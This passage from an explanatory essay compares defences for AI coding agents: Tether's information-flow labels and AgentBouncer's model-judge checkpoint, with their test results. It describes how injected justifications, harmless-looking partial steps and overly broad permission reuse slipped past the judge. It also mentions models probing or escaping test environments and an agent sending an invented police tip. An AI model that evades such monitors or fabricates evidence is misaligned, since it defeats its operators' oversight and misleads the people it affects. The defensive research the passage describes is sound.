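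1. Upload the status report. Tether allows this because the report is public.
2. Copy the inventory into the report. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report as sensitive.
3. Upload the report again, using exactly the same command as before. Tether refuses.

The two uploads have the same destination, method and fields. A schema check would accept both or reject both unless it could detect the inventory in the body.

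A script's effects are often hard to predict from its text, so Tether runs commands in a disposable layer on top of the file system and checks what they do against a policy. It records each command's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), while a local proxy intercepts any network requests. Tether then translates the system calls into a few abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits the actions, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

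The labels follow a small set of rules. Let σ(f) be the label of file f, and let T be the label of everything the agent has read so far. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive one that covers both, so Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive. In slightly simplified form:

- when the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f);
- when the agent writes to f, σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T;
- when a command copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f);
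- an upload of f goes ahead only if σ(f) is Public.

Copying data between files doesn't change T, because the data doesn't enter the model's context. The agent can therefore move a confidential file and still upload an unrelated public one. This partly solves the labelling problem in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, where one confidential file made everything the agent sent afterwards confidential. But once the agent has read the inventory itself, T becomes Sensitive, and so does every report the agent writes afterwards, even a harmless one.

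When Tether can't follow the data inside a program that reads one file and then writes another, it treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the program wrote something unrelated. This causes some false alarms, but it avoids missing a transfer that Tether could have tracked.

Sistla and colleagues write the policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A policy writer can prove, for instance, that a policy never permits network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The proof covers the policy but not the translation from system calls to abstract actions, so an error in the translation could still let data out.

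Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two collections of software tasks, some of which included a hidden harmful task. They used a single policy throughout, changing only the initial labels between tasks. The tests covered 344 harmful runs and 1,590 harmless ones. Among the runs whose actions Tether could trace, it blocked every attack, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% on one collection and 5.0% on the other.

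The perfect score leaves out two groups of attacks. The first group involved systems such as databases and background services. Tether can block all contact with these systems but can't trace individual pieces of data through them. The second group was purely semantic, meaning the attacks did harm without breaking any rule about where data may go. Sistla and colleagues argue that no formal rule could prevent these attacks without making the agent less useful. The false police tip would belong in the second group because it moved no sensitive data.

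An egress proxy can enforce some stateful rules without a system like Tether. It could record that the coding agent has fetched a confidential report and then block any comment the agent tries to post on a public issue. But it wouldn't detect the copying in the second step of the example, because that happens on the agent's machine. The operator would have to monitor the machine as well, or treat everything the agent sends after fetching the report as confidential.

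### Letting a model judge each action

Having a model judge content can handle some cases that fixed rules can't describe. For example, AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's checkpoint for coding agents, intercepts each system call before the operating system carries it out, and a proxy does the same for network requests. Most decisions don't involve the model, because 60 general rules permit routine actions, such as running standard system programs, and AgentBouncer reuses decisions from earlier in the same task. In a task without an attack, it made about 28,000 decisions, of which only 7.8 on average went to the model.

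For each of those, the model receives the user's task, the agent's stated reason, the current tool call and the action itself. It refuses unsafe actions even if they seem necessary, and permits safe ones that the task clearly requires. For other actions, the less necessary the action looks, the higher the model's confidence that it is safe must be.

The verdict can therefore change with the task. Joos and Pradel give the example of adding a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a user opens a shell. If the user asked to change a setting, this is a normal way to do it, so the model should allow it. If the user only asked for an update to the project's documentation, the edit is unnecessary and could plant malicious code, so the model should refuse. A rule that always allowed or always blocked the edit would get one of these cases wrong.

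The researchers tested AgentBouncer on the 340 attacks described earlier, which cover 85 harmful goals. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the judge.

| | No supervision | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.41% | 10.59% |
| Tasks solved when there was no attack | 71.47% | 72.94% |
| Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence | none | 0.25% |
| Average time per task | 60 seconds | 108 seconds |

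The judge slowed the agent but rarely stopped harmless tool calls from working. AgentBouncer refused at least one action in 3.42% of these calls, but most of them still worked because the program didn't need the refused action. The extra model calls cost less than half a cent per task. With a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as both agent and judge, 7.65% of attacks succeeded.

These figures don't measure how well a model would judge API calls, because many of the attacks deleted files, read passwords or stopped other programs without using the network. A proxy for API calls would not see those attacks. The results for network attacks are more relevant. AgentBouncer could read the URL and body of each web request, and it judged the connection to the attacker safe in 2 of 100 network attacks. AgentSentinel, a rival system that could see neither, made the same mistake in 32 of 100. The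 systems differ in other ways, but this suggests that a model judging requests needs them decrypted, just as a schema check does.

Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded were partial steps that didn't look harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might contain something sensitive. Attacks succeeded more often when injected text in the task gave a plausible reason for the action (14.12%, compared with 7.06% for the rest). Of the 20 attacks that wrote malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, 5 succeeded. The judge could see which file the agent was changing but not what it was writing, so showing it the content might help. Two more attacks got through because AgentBouncer had reused an earlier permission too broadly.

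### Adaptability and missed attacks

Joos and Pradel also tried AgentBouncer without the model, so that it refused everything outside its general rules. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. Fixed rules could do better than this, because the 60 rules weren't written for any particular task, and the failures came mainly from refusing to let the agent change files in the repository it was supposed to fix. A company could permit those changes with one more rule. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. The coding agent's API calls fit that description better than the full range of what it does on its own machine.

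A miss rate of about one in ten is high for a checkpoint that has to stop determined attackers. If each attempt had an independent 10.59% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since no attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories tested and a few categories accounted for most of the successes. But the attacks also came from a fixed set, and an attacker who could reword them after each refusal might do better. A schema gives the same result for the same request every time, so it has no such miss rate for the rules it contains.

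After refusing an action, AgentBouncer lets the agent continue, so a false alarm usually does little harm, but an attack may get another chance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response. A classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents a second attempt within the task, but a false alarm also ends the task. The police tip would fall outside the classifier's stated targets, since Claude was supposed to be on the internet and wasn't trying to escape.

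A judge with broader instructions might have caught the tip. It could have reasoned that a language model can't have seen anyone near a murder scene, or that people shouldn't send invented evidence to the police. The strongest evidence against the tip, though, was that the page contained no description of a suspect. AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from its judge because they may contain injected instructions, and a judge restricted in the same way would not have seen the page. Showing the judge the page would give it that evidence, but would also give an attacker who controls a page a way to influence the judge.

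The order of the checks determines how much harm a mistake by the judge can do. In AgentBouncer, the model can permit actions that no fixed rule covers, so its mistakes can give the agent new access. For API calls, the operator could apply the schema and the list of operations first, then let the judge refuse some of the requests that pass. A mistaken approval would then permit only what the fixed rules already allowed. The judge would also review fewer requests, which would reduce the delay.

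For the coding agent, it makes sense to use the judge only on free text that other people will receive, such as comments on public issues. A password in a public comment is exposed as soon as the site publishes it, so the judge has to check the comment before the request is sent. The bug fix goes to a human reviewer before anyone merges it, and the reviewer can notice a wrong branch or a change unrelated to the bug and reject it before it reaches the shop.
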